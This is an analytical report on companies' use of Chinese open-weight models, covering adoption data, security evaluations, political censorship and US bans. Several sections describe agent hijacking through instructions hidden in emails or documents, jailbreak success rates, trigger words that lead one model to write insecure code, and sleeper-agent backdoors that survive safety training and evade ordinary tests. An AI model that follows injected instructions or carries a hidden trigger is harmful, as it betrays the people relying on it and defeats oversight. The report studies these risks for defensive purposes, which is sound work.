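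Low prices didn't win open models many customers at first. The investor Tunguz (2025) found in December that open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed ones, yet their share of use on OpenRouter had stayed at around 22–25% over the previous year, apart from a brief rise to 35%, so closed labs could still charge more. Eleven months later, open-weight models accounted for more than three-quarters of OpenRouter's tokens.

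Open models were already cheap in 2025, so price alone can't explain the change. OpenRouter attributes it to open models becoming good enough to work as agents during 2026, which suggests that price matters little until a model can do the job. Price per token also matters more with agents because they use far more tokens than people do. A developer whose chatbot costs $20 a month has little reason to look for a cheaper model, but one whose agents cost $20,000 a month has a strong reason to.

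The same data are a poor guide to how sensitive buyers are to price. Between early January and late November, the average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 84%, and the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold. But part of the price fall resulted from buyers' choices, so it can't have caused them. 凤凰网科技 reported that OpenRouter attributes 28% of the decline to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to their reuse of cached input. The spread of agents would also have increased the number of tokens even if prices had stayed the same.

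A price change for a single model is a cleaner test, and DeepSeek raised its API prices sharply over the summer. Two of its models were still the most used on OpenRouter for five consecutive weeks up to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That suggests many customers will accept a higher price if the model is still relatively cheap. But some may have bought from other hosts that hadn't raised their prices, and we don't know how much customers would have used the models at the old price, so we can't tell how many DeepSeek lost.

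Kharazian's conclusion that Fable 5 had reached the limit of what businesses will pay is less certain than it looks, because it rests on data from July, when Anthropic restored the model after the export order. Fable accounted for 11.4% of business spending with Anthropic that month, but some customers may have stayed with another model because they didn't trust Fable to remain available or disliked its data-retention rule.

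### Companies that stay away

None of these measures counts the companies that considered a Chinese model and rejected it. Those companies don't appear in download data, and spending data doesn't distinguish them from companies that never considered one. Companies that use Chinese models are also hard to count, because few have publicly disclosed it.

Developers don't always choose models on price and quality alone. Tanium's technology chief, for example, hesitated to offer customers Chinese models despite their performance. Anysphere built its flagship product on Kimi and later started looking into alternatives, giving Congress a reason unrelated to the model's performance.

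## What testing shows about the security of Chinese models

Running a Chinese model on American servers, as Airbnb does with Qwen, keeps the data away from the lab that trained the model. But the lab's training still affects whether the model resists attacks, slants its answers or writes unsafe code.

### Who can see the data

When a developer uses a Chinese lab's own API, the lab receives every request in readable form, because its model can't process encrypted text. The lab can keep these requests, and the Chinese authorities may be able to demand them.

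The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* also summarises researchers' concerns about DeepSeek's website. Ivan Tsarynny found that the site gives each user a digital "fingerprint" that can be used to track them on other websites. A second group of experts confirmed that the login system had a link to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the US government barred from the American market in 2019. One of them saw no data going to China Mobile in his tests but thought the link was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. Developers who only use the API may never load the login page, but their requests still go to DeepSeek.

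Using the model through an American host removes most of this risk. The host can still see the data, so its contract should specify how long it keeps requests and where it processes them. A reseller such as OpenRouter can send requests for one model to several hosts, and the Chinese lab may be one of them unless the developer excludes it.

Self-hosting keeps the data in house. Weights are only numbers and can't send data, but the software around them can. Some older file formats for weights can also carry hidden code, so it is safer to use a format that stores only the numbers and to block the server's outgoing connections. An agent with access to email or the web can also leak data, wherever the model is hosted.

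### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

Jailbreaking is usually done by a model's own user, to get help that the model should refuse. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. A company that uses a model to process invoices has little reason to fear jailbreaks by its own accountants, but any supplier could send it an invoice with hidden instructions.

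CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. The results therefore apply to the models, not to DeepSeek's own service.

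NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the attacks worked, and the rate could still be low.

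With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". He had a political interest in that conclusion, but a gap of 86 percentage points is too large to be explained by how the results were presented.

A newer Chinese model did much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, testers placed agents in a simulated workspace of invented emails, calendar entries and documents, where they hid instructions for one of four malicious tasks. They used practice cases to find which of 31 publicly known attacks worked best against each model for each task and hiding place. They then tried the chosen attacks on new cases, and none hijacked GLM-5.2.

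A lab can train its model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new ones for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, and CAISI ran it five times per model, so small differences in the ranking don't mean much.

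GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. CAISI sent it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building exploits step by step without openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

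Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts it completed all 32 steps of the network attack, although the network had no active defenders. This is worrying for potential victims, but the two institutes did not test whether a customer's K3-based agent would be easy to hijack.

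CAISI's published security results have many such gaps:

| Model | Published | Hijacking | Safeguards against misuse | Chinese Communist Party messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow an attacker | Answered 94% of malicious requests with a jailbreak (US models: 8%) | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading party claims as US models |
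| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No result | No result | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No public attack worked | Refused most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-building tasks | No result |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No result | Did not prevent attempts to build exploits | No result |

Some of the delays have been political. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. The joint K3 assessment came out a week after the model did, which suggests testing isn't the main cause of delay.

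Test results also go out of date quickly. According to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, just over five weeks after the assessment of GLM-5.2. A developer can't assume that the new model resists hijacking as well as the old one.

### Is the problem China, open weights or weak training?

American models are also vulnerable to hijacking. CAISI has described a contest in which participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once. An agent that handles money or passwords needs protection whichever model it runs on.

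CAISI's test setup also accounts for some of the gap. In the 2026 security tests, it ran the American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, including safety classifiers. It ran the Chinese models without added safeguards, as a company would if it downloaded the weights and did nothing else. Both choices are realistic, but the results partly compare a finished service with a bare model. A developer could add classifiers to GLM-5.2, and the tests didn't measure how much of the gap that would close.

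Some weaknesses come with open weights, whatever country the model is from. Anyone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards, so CAISI treats its jailbreak results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. OpenAI's gpt-oss has the same weakness. This matters less to a company that only wants to protect its own product, because outsiders can't alter the copy on its servers.

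Training also seems to matter a lot. All the open-weight models in CAISI's 2026 tests came from Chinese labs, but GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the others. One wouldn't expect this difference if resistance depended mainly on a lab's nationality.

Comparing Chinese models with American open-weight ones would be the best way to separate these explanations. CAISI included gpt-oss in its 2025 evaluation, but its announcement combines the American models' security results into a single figure. All the American models in the 2026 security tests were closed. The published results therefore support a warning about particular models, such as R1-0528, much better than they support a general claim that Chinese models are easier to attack.

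### Political censorship

China's government has a more direct influence on what models say about politics. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, note that AI services in China must meet strict censorship standards set by law. A lab can comply by filtering requests and answers on its own service, by training the model to avoid certain subjects, or both. A foreign developer who downloads the weights doesn't get the service's filters, but the model still reflects any such training.

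CAISI asks a model questions on subjects where the Chinese Communist Party has a known position, then calculates the share of the party's talking points that the model's answers agree with. In December 2025, CAISI reported that the share for Kimi K2 Thinking was about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as for DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The share was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic, so a company that tested K2 only in English would have missed most of the problem.

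Chinese models can also insert Chinese Communist Party messaging into answers about other countries. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities outside China. Kimi switched to party messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Sometimes the answer left out the country in the question altogether. The models switched regardless of the country's relations with China, so removing questions about Taiwan or Tibet from a product wouldn't solve the problem.

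It is unclear how easily developers can remove the slant through training. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a more encouraging example. A DeepSeek model generated a claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. A model distilled from it generated an answer that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

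Both findings can be true, because developers adapt models in different ways and on different data. Neither justifies assuming that a derived model is free of the original's slant, so a developer has to test for it by asking the model relevant questions.

The slant hardly matters for many products, since a summary of a complaint about a late delivery, for example, has no political content. It matters much more in a news app, a homework helper or a tool that screens human rights documents. CAISI's test measures only agreement with Beijing, so an American model could get a low score and still have a different political slant.

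### Insecure code and sensitive words

Political training may also affect a model's work on tasks that have nothing to do with politics. The main evidence is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which tested DeepSeek R1 on 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. The company paired each task with 121 versions of an opening instruction that told the model whom it was coding for. One version mentioned a financial institution, for example, and another added that the institution was in Tibet. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

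A second AI model rated how secure each answer was. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the instruction, and 27.2% of the time when the instruction mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred.

The evidence for that particular increase is fairly weak. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers. If the 19% figure is also based on 250 answers, the gap is a little over twice its standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance. With 120 comparisons, chance would produce one or two increases that large. But chance wouldn't explain why the increases involved Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. CrowdStrike also reports that several of the changes were statistically significant.

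The scoring may also have introduced errors. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the AI judge was right about which code was vulnerable 91% of the time. CrowdStrike doesn't mention hiding the political words from the judge, so those words could have influenced its ratings as well as R1's code.

A follow-up test had a clearer result. The researchers asked R1 for a complete web application in a prompt full of sensitive terms about Uyghurs. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and a page for managing users, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. They repeated the test several times and found severe flaws each time. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

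R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. The researchers ran the raw weights, so these refusals must have come from training rather than a filter on DeepSeek's service, and hosting the model in the United States would not remove them.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that R1 learned to associate certain groups with negative things, and that this affected its programming. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others. Lawfare considers the concern justified for Chinese models, though CrowdStrike cautions that any model might have its own trigger words.

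CrowdStrike's report doesn't help much with that comparison. It gives the rates at which two Western open-weight models normally produce vulnerable code, but not how the sensitive words changed those rates. It also covers a model from January 2025, and current Chinese models may be better or worse. A smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, often showed an even stronger bias than R1 itself, so a model built on an American one can still have the problem.

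### Hidden triggers

R1's bad code was probably an accident, but a lab could train a model to do something similar on purpose. It would mix ordinary training examples with some that pair a chosen cue, such as a phrase, a date or a company's name, with a different kind of answer. The model would then behave normally until the cue appeared. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this backdoor. Training the model on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour could even teach it to recognise the real cue more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

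Ordinary tests are bad at finding backdoors because they only work if they happen to include the cue that triggers the bad behaviour. CrowdStrike could guess which subjects might be sensitive for a Chinese model, but if the cue were a random string of ten letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities, and 30,250 prompts would have almost no chance of including the right one. Reading the weights doesn't help much either, since nobody can yet reliably spot a rule in them such as "add a flaw if the customer is a bank". Even if someone came across the bad behaviour, they could easily take one insecure line of code for an ordinary mistake.

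Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate hidden trigger, or backdoor, in a released Chinese model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI's work under its new name, lists backdoors among the things the US government body should look for in adversaries' systems. The evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models described above report no backdoors. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee warned in November that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, but that warning concerns the limits of testing and is not evidence of a backdoor.

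The lack of a known backdoor is only mildly reassuring, because the available tests would probably miss one with a well-made trigger. Labs do have a commercial reason not to plant one, since researchers can examine published weights for years and one proven backdoor could ruin a lab's foreign business. That reason would count for less if the Chinese government ordered the lab to do it.

In principle, a closed American model could contain a hidden trigger too. Its customers can't examine the weights, and the lab can change the model on its servers at any time. A developer who trusts the American lab more is relying on its reputation and on American law rather than on test results, though that may be reasonable.

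### The September 2026 advisory

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI formally accused Chinese labs of deliberate wrongdoing in how they build their models, specifically the large-scale distillation of American models.

The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic had accused only three of the six in February. The agencies also think the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, a weaker claim than saying it directed it.

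In the advisory, the agencies allege that the companies bought access through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which got around the American labs' country blocks. They also say that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money, and that software automatically switched to another route if a lab blocked one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes that the agencies don't object to distillation itself.

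The agencies wrote the advisory to warn organisations about these methods and recommend ways to reduce their impact. The advice is most useful to the American labs and to the cloud providers and resellers whose services the campaigns use. A company that resells model access, or lets contractors share its accounts, could be unknowingly helping one of these campaigns.

The distillation accusations don't establish that the resulting models are unsafe to run. Distillation doesn't make a model leak data or respond to a secret cue. It might explain some weak safeguards, since a lab can copy a rival's abilities without copying its precautions. But hijacking and jailbreak tests measure those weaknesses directly, so a developer worried about security will learn more from them than from the advisory.

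### Precautions for each risk

The most broadly useful precaution is to limit what the model can do. An instruction to email the company's passwords to a stranger will fail if the agent can't read the passwords or can't send email without a person's approval. This works for American models too, and whether the instruction came from a hijacker, a hidden trigger or an ordinary mistake. But an agent that needs frequent approval saves less time.

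Other precautions are more specific:

| Risk | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese lab sees the data | Use an American host or self-host, and exclude the lab's own service from any reseller's routing | An outside host can still see the data |
| Users jailbreak the product | Add classifiers that check requests and answers | New jailbreaks that the classifiers miss |
| Outsiders hijack an agent | Restrict its permissions, and require approval for payments, messages and running downloaded code | Harm from the actions it may still take alone |
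| Political slant | Test in every language the product supports, and send political questions to another model | Slanted answers on subjects nobody tested |
| Insecure code | Scan and review all code before use, and leave irrelevant names and places out of the instructions | Flaws that the scans and reviewers miss |
| Hidden triggers | Run the model on isolated machines and check important output independently | A trigger that no test has found |

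Developers can easily remove irrelevant names from their instructions. In CrowdStrike's study, the sensitive words were in the opening instruction and had no bearing on the programming task, so a developer could have deleted them. This isn't always possible, since a human rights group may need its real name on its website.

CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting where it will be used, because general benchmarks aren't enough. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers, and it warned that results from the labs' own services or other hosts could differ. A developer should therefore test the version that the chosen host runs and repeat the tests whenever the host changes it.

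Self-hosting makes it easier for a company to keep running the same model it tested. The company can record a checksum of the weights, confirm later that the file hasn't changed, and keep using that version for as long as it likes. With a closed model, it has to retest whenever the lab updates the model, and the lab may not announce every update.

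## Bans, licence changes and cut-offs that developers must plan for

No technical barrier prevents a company from running its own copy of a Chinese model indefinitely, but the law or the company's customers may stop accepting it. As of early December 2026, American restrictions on using Chinese models apply mostly to government, and an ordinary business can still download Qwen or Kimi and build a product on it.

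### Limits on government use

The broadest federal restriction applies to a single lab, DeepSeek. In an order dated 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The order became public on 20 October, when the notice appeared in the Federal Register, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as IANS's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

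The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This clearly includes a helpdesk tool that runs on a DeepSeek model. It is less clear whether it includes ordinary software whose programmers used a DeepSeek coding assistant, though they arguably developed it using DeepSeek. Agencies will struggle to find even the clear cases. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes third-party products as a major tracking problem.

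Most of the dangers DHS lists come from DeepSeek's own app and service. Its servers are in China, it collects personal information when people open accounts, and researchers found serious flaws in its iPhone app. None of this affects a copy of the weights on an American server. But DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and the order has no exemption for self-hosting, so a supplier can't comply by moving the model to an American data centre.

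Agencies have 60 days from the order to ask for an exception, if they have a "compelling justification" such as harm to a critical function. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared. A supplier that first heard of the order in October may have had no chance to ask its agency customer to apply for an exception.

DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets officials exclude a supplier from federal purchasing on security grounds. The government has little experience with exclusion orders. It issued the first public one in September 2025, against the software company Acronis AG, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. The order barred contractors from supplying Acronis products to covered agencies under new or modified contracts.

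Contractors also have to worry about the technology they use themselves. After the Acronis order, National Law Review noted that they were left to guess what counted as prohibited "use" under the standard contract clause, and whether they had to report it. A company might sell an agency a product with no Chinese technology in it but run a DeepSeek model in its own billing department. Its lawyers may well tell it to drop the model anyway, because replacing it would cost less than arguing about the clause.

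Other limits on DeepSeek are older and mostly narrower:

| Restriction | Date | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department ban | 2025 | Government devices |
| US Navy directive | 2025 | Use by members of the Navy |
| New York State ban | 2025 | State government devices and networks |
| Virginia executive order | February 2025 | State devices and networks, including when contractors use them |
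| Federal law | December 2025 | National security systems in the intelligence field |

The Commerce, Navy and New York entries come from Farrell (2026), *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*. Texas also acted early in 2025. Virginia's order covers devices that the state owns or leases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, and also prohibits visitors from using DeepSeek on the state's wireless network.

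These rules rarely mention any Chinese lab other than DeepSeek. That may change. In early 2025, lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A company that sells to several states has to check each state's rules.

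On 1 October the General Services Administration issued new terms for federal purchases of AI, which agencies can use immediately while formal rulemaking continues (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A bidder should read the AI clause in each new contract, even if it has sold the same product to the same agency before.

### An American lab under the same law

Developers who buy American can also face this kind of exclusion. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. The judges relied on a broad reading of the 2018 Act that DHS used against DeepSeek, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

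The ruling makes Anthropic's position with defence customers much weaker than it was in June, when a court had temporarily blocked the Pentagon's label. Lawyers at Blank Rome now advise government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A startup with one defence customer therefore faces a similar problem with Claude and DeepSeek, although the government's complaints about the two companies have almost nothing in common.

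The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms, so a security test would not have predicted it. A supplier to the government needs to track its model developer's relations with Washington as well as the model's quality, and should be able to switch models without rebuilding its product.

### What an Entity List entry forbids

Zhipu (Z.ai) is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, yet Americans still download its GLM models, and Cloudflare sells access to them. This is legal because the list restricts what people can send to listed companies, and downloading weights doesn't send Zhipu anything controlled.

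In November 2026 the Commerce Department added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, on the usual terms. Exporters now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be denied, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The department cited a significant risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users. It didn't say that any had, but a risk is enough for a listing.

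For a developer who uses a listed lab's models, the consequences depend on what goes back to the lab:

- Downloading published weights and running them privately sends the lab nothing.
- Renting the model from an American host sends requests to the host, not to the lab.
- Using the lab's own API sends it every request. If a request contains a company's unpublished source code or technical designs, it could count as an export that needs a licence, even if the material is quite ordinary.
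- Helping the lab privately, for example by sending engineers' notes on how to run its model faster, raises the same problem. Published information is generally outside the export rules.

Programmers can easily overlook the API case because they don't think of pasting code into a chat window as exporting it. The API case gives American companies a legal reason to avoid Z.ai's own service, besides the privacy reasons.

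DeepSeek nearly joined Zhipu on the list. A panel of officials from several departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but by June the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The delay had little to do with how dangerous DeepSeek was. A listing could go ahead quickly if relations with China worsened, because officials had already done their review.

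If the department listed Moonshot AI, companies could still run Kimi K3. Large hosts would face more legal risk, because K3's licence requires them to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Signing the agreement and paying Moonshot are not exports, but any unpublished technical help they gave Moonshot under it might count as one.

### What could reach private companies

The most direct proposal in Congress would still apply only to government. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, is promoting a No Adversarial AI Act that would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal IT systems. In the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he says the bill would build on the DHS order. If it passed, agencies would have to treat Qwen, Kimi and GLM the way they now treat DeepSeek.

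The government would need a different legal power to restrict private use, and it already has one over foreign information technology. The Commerce Department used it in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop new sales after a month and updates after about 100 days. Customers could legally keep using the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

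A similar ban on a Chinese lab would be less effective, because an open-weight model doesn't need daily updates and the lab may not be selling anything to the American company that runs it. The government could more easily stop new licensing agreements, API sales and hosting.

Congress could instead make hosts liable for offering Chinese models. Its 2024 law against TikTok works this way, fining app stores and hosting companies, rather than users, up to $5,000 for each user of the app. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores when the law took effect in January 2025. They restored it only in mid-February, even though President Trump had promised soon after taking office to temporarily not enforce the law. Cloud companies would probably be just as cautious, because they sell hundreds of other products and the possible penalties would be very large. A developer who rents Kimi from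 an American host could then lose it almost as suddenly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5, while one who self-hosts would have more time.

Financial sanctions on a lab would be harsher still, because they generally forbid Americans to pay it, sign contracts with it or deal in its property. The main emergency-powers law exempts trade in informational materials, such as books and films, but it is unclear whether model weights would qualify.

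If sanctions made it illegal to sign a new agreement with Moonshot, a large host would have no right under the licence to sell access to K3, even if the government never mentioned the weights. Internal users of K3, and anyone using a model under the MIT licence, would not have this problem, because they don't have to sign an agreement.

### The House committees' recommendations

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee released a report that goes further than current law but isn't binding. It contains 12 recommendations, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The most consequential would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

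Barring models from contract work would affect many more companies than the DHS order does. It would cover every Chinese lab, and it could apply to the tools a contractor uses to do the work as well as the product it delivers. The infrastructure proposal would extend to private businesses, such as electricity companies, that may not sell anything to the government. The number affected would depend on which functions counted as sensitive. A power company's system for balancing the grid would presumably count, but its assistant for billing questions might not.

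The committees also want a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other AI components inside a product. Such records would have helped the companies that subscribed to Cursor before anyone had identified the Kimi model inside it. Of the committees' recommendations, this is the one a developer loses least by adopting early. A company that already keeps such a list can answer a customer's questionnaire in an afternoon, and the DHS order gives federal customers a reason to send questionnaires.

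Listing a model's ancestors can be hard because some of the many models derived from Qwen are based on other derivatives. A small vendor may not know that the model it bought began as Qwen. Any standard would have to settle how far back a vendor must look, and whether a model counts as Chinese if an American company trained it on a Chinese model's answers but never used its weights.

The remaining proposals include an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, more sharing of information about threats, and penalties for illicitly distilling American models. The open-weight initiative would help developers most, since a ban is much easier to comply with when they can switch to an equally good model. If Congress adopted the bans first, companies would have to move to weaker open models or pay for closed ones.

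Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities would, as always, ignore security in pursuit of "a lower front end cost". That is a good argument for rules in critical infrastructure, where other people suffer if a company's choice goes wrong. It is a less convincing argument for restricting a company like Airbnb, which bears most of the consequences of its own mistakes and already runs its Chinese models on American servers.

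### How far the Huawei and DJI comparison holds

The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's equipment and DJI's drones, which they see as cheap products that Washington restricted too late. Police departments, farmers and power companies were already flying DJI drones when the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

The comparison is strongest on how the products spread. Developers choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough, and no single company has much reason to think about what happens if everyone does the same. Both technologies are also hard to find once they are in use, and a renamed model is even harder to trace. A House investigation found in August that Chinese telecoms firms still had footholds in American networks despite years of federal action (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom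 risks*).

But replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing Huawei's radios, as DoorDash's answers suggest. Replacing the radios meant sending crews to towers across rural America and buying new equipment, whereas software teams already replace their models regularly because better ones come out every few months.

A company that runs downloaded weights also needs nothing more from the lab that made them. A phone network, by contrast, depends on its equipment maker for updates, spare parts and repairs, each of which gives the maker some leverage or a possible way into the network. This difference weakens the argument that cheap open weights will trap users, at least for the versions they already have.

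Some users are still exposed to that kind of leverage. A company that calls DeepSeek's API can lose access or face a higher price, as DeepSeek's customers did over the summer. A host that needs Moonshot's permission to sell K3 depends on Moonshot in an ordinary commercial way. These users chose a service or a contract, so their position is closer to a Huawei customer's.

The restrictions on DJI drones are the more useful precedent for planning. The December 2025 action restricted new models and components but let people keep flying the drones they already had. If the government treated AI the same way, a company could keep the Chinese model in its product but not adopt the next one. Existing drones would still do their job for years, but a coding model that can't be upgraded might fall behind its competitors in a few months, so companies could still have to switch even if the rule let them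 keep the old model.

### American models abroad

In June 2026, being in a country allied with the United States didn't protect companies from the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and American organisations regained access to Mythos first.

Foreign customers can easily complain about this, but changing suppliers is much harder. Ramp's spending data show that American businesses didn't abandon Anthropic in July, but they had less reason to leave than a bank in Frankfurt or a software company in Bangalore. Improvements in open-weight models explain the worldwide move to them on OpenRouter better than the June order does.

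Two earlier disputes give a better idea of how foreign organisations behave. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi and turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for email. Microsoft restored services within about a week. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. News emerged in October 2025 that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

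Nayara had no choice and found another supplier within days, while the court, which still had a working system, took months just to produce a plan. Fable's foreign customers were more like the court, because Anthropic's older models stayed available. Fable also came back after 19 days, which is less time than many large companies need to approve a new supplier. Public promises to reduce dependence on American AI are therefore weak evidence that customers will switch. A signed contract with another supplier, or traffic that has already moved, would be much stronger evidence.

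### Mistral and other local options

Europe's best-known alternative is Mistral, a French lab that sells access to its models and publishes many of them. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a European company can run the model itself or buy the service from Mistral. In India, the government chose the startup Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a national model that would work well in Indian languages.

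A local model can be the best choice on merit, for example if it handles Marathi or German legal documents better than Claude does. For the hardest coding and security work, developers who switch away from the leading American models would probably get somewhat worse results.

Using a local supplier doesn't completely remove American influence. Mistral runs its models on Nvidia chips, whose export the US government controls. But a chip restriction works slowly, by limiting how much computing power a lab can add, so it wouldn't suddenly cut off a French customer's service.

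A foreign company can also protect itself against a cut-off with an American model, as long as it has the weights. OpenAI can't disable a copy of gpt-oss on a server in Frankfurt, and export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public. But gpt-oss is far less capable than the closed models OpenAI sells.

Chinese open-weight models offer more capability, but foreign governments also restrict them. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to IANS. A South Korean software company could therefore have trouble selling its government a product built on DeepSeek. It would also have lost access to Fable in June.

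### Chinese companies and American tools

Chinese companies have had to plan for losing American models for longer than anyone else, because the labs had their own country blocks before the June order. The Chinese company Alibaba added its own restriction in July 2026, when it banned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Anthropic's rules already excluded Alibaba, so the company wasn't giving up a service it could count on. A ban of this kind mainly stops employees from using unofficial accounts. Alibaba may have wanted that because a coding tool sends parts of a company's code to the model's developer, here a direct competitor. It may also have considered that unofficial accounts can close without warning and that its programmers can use its own Qwen models instead.

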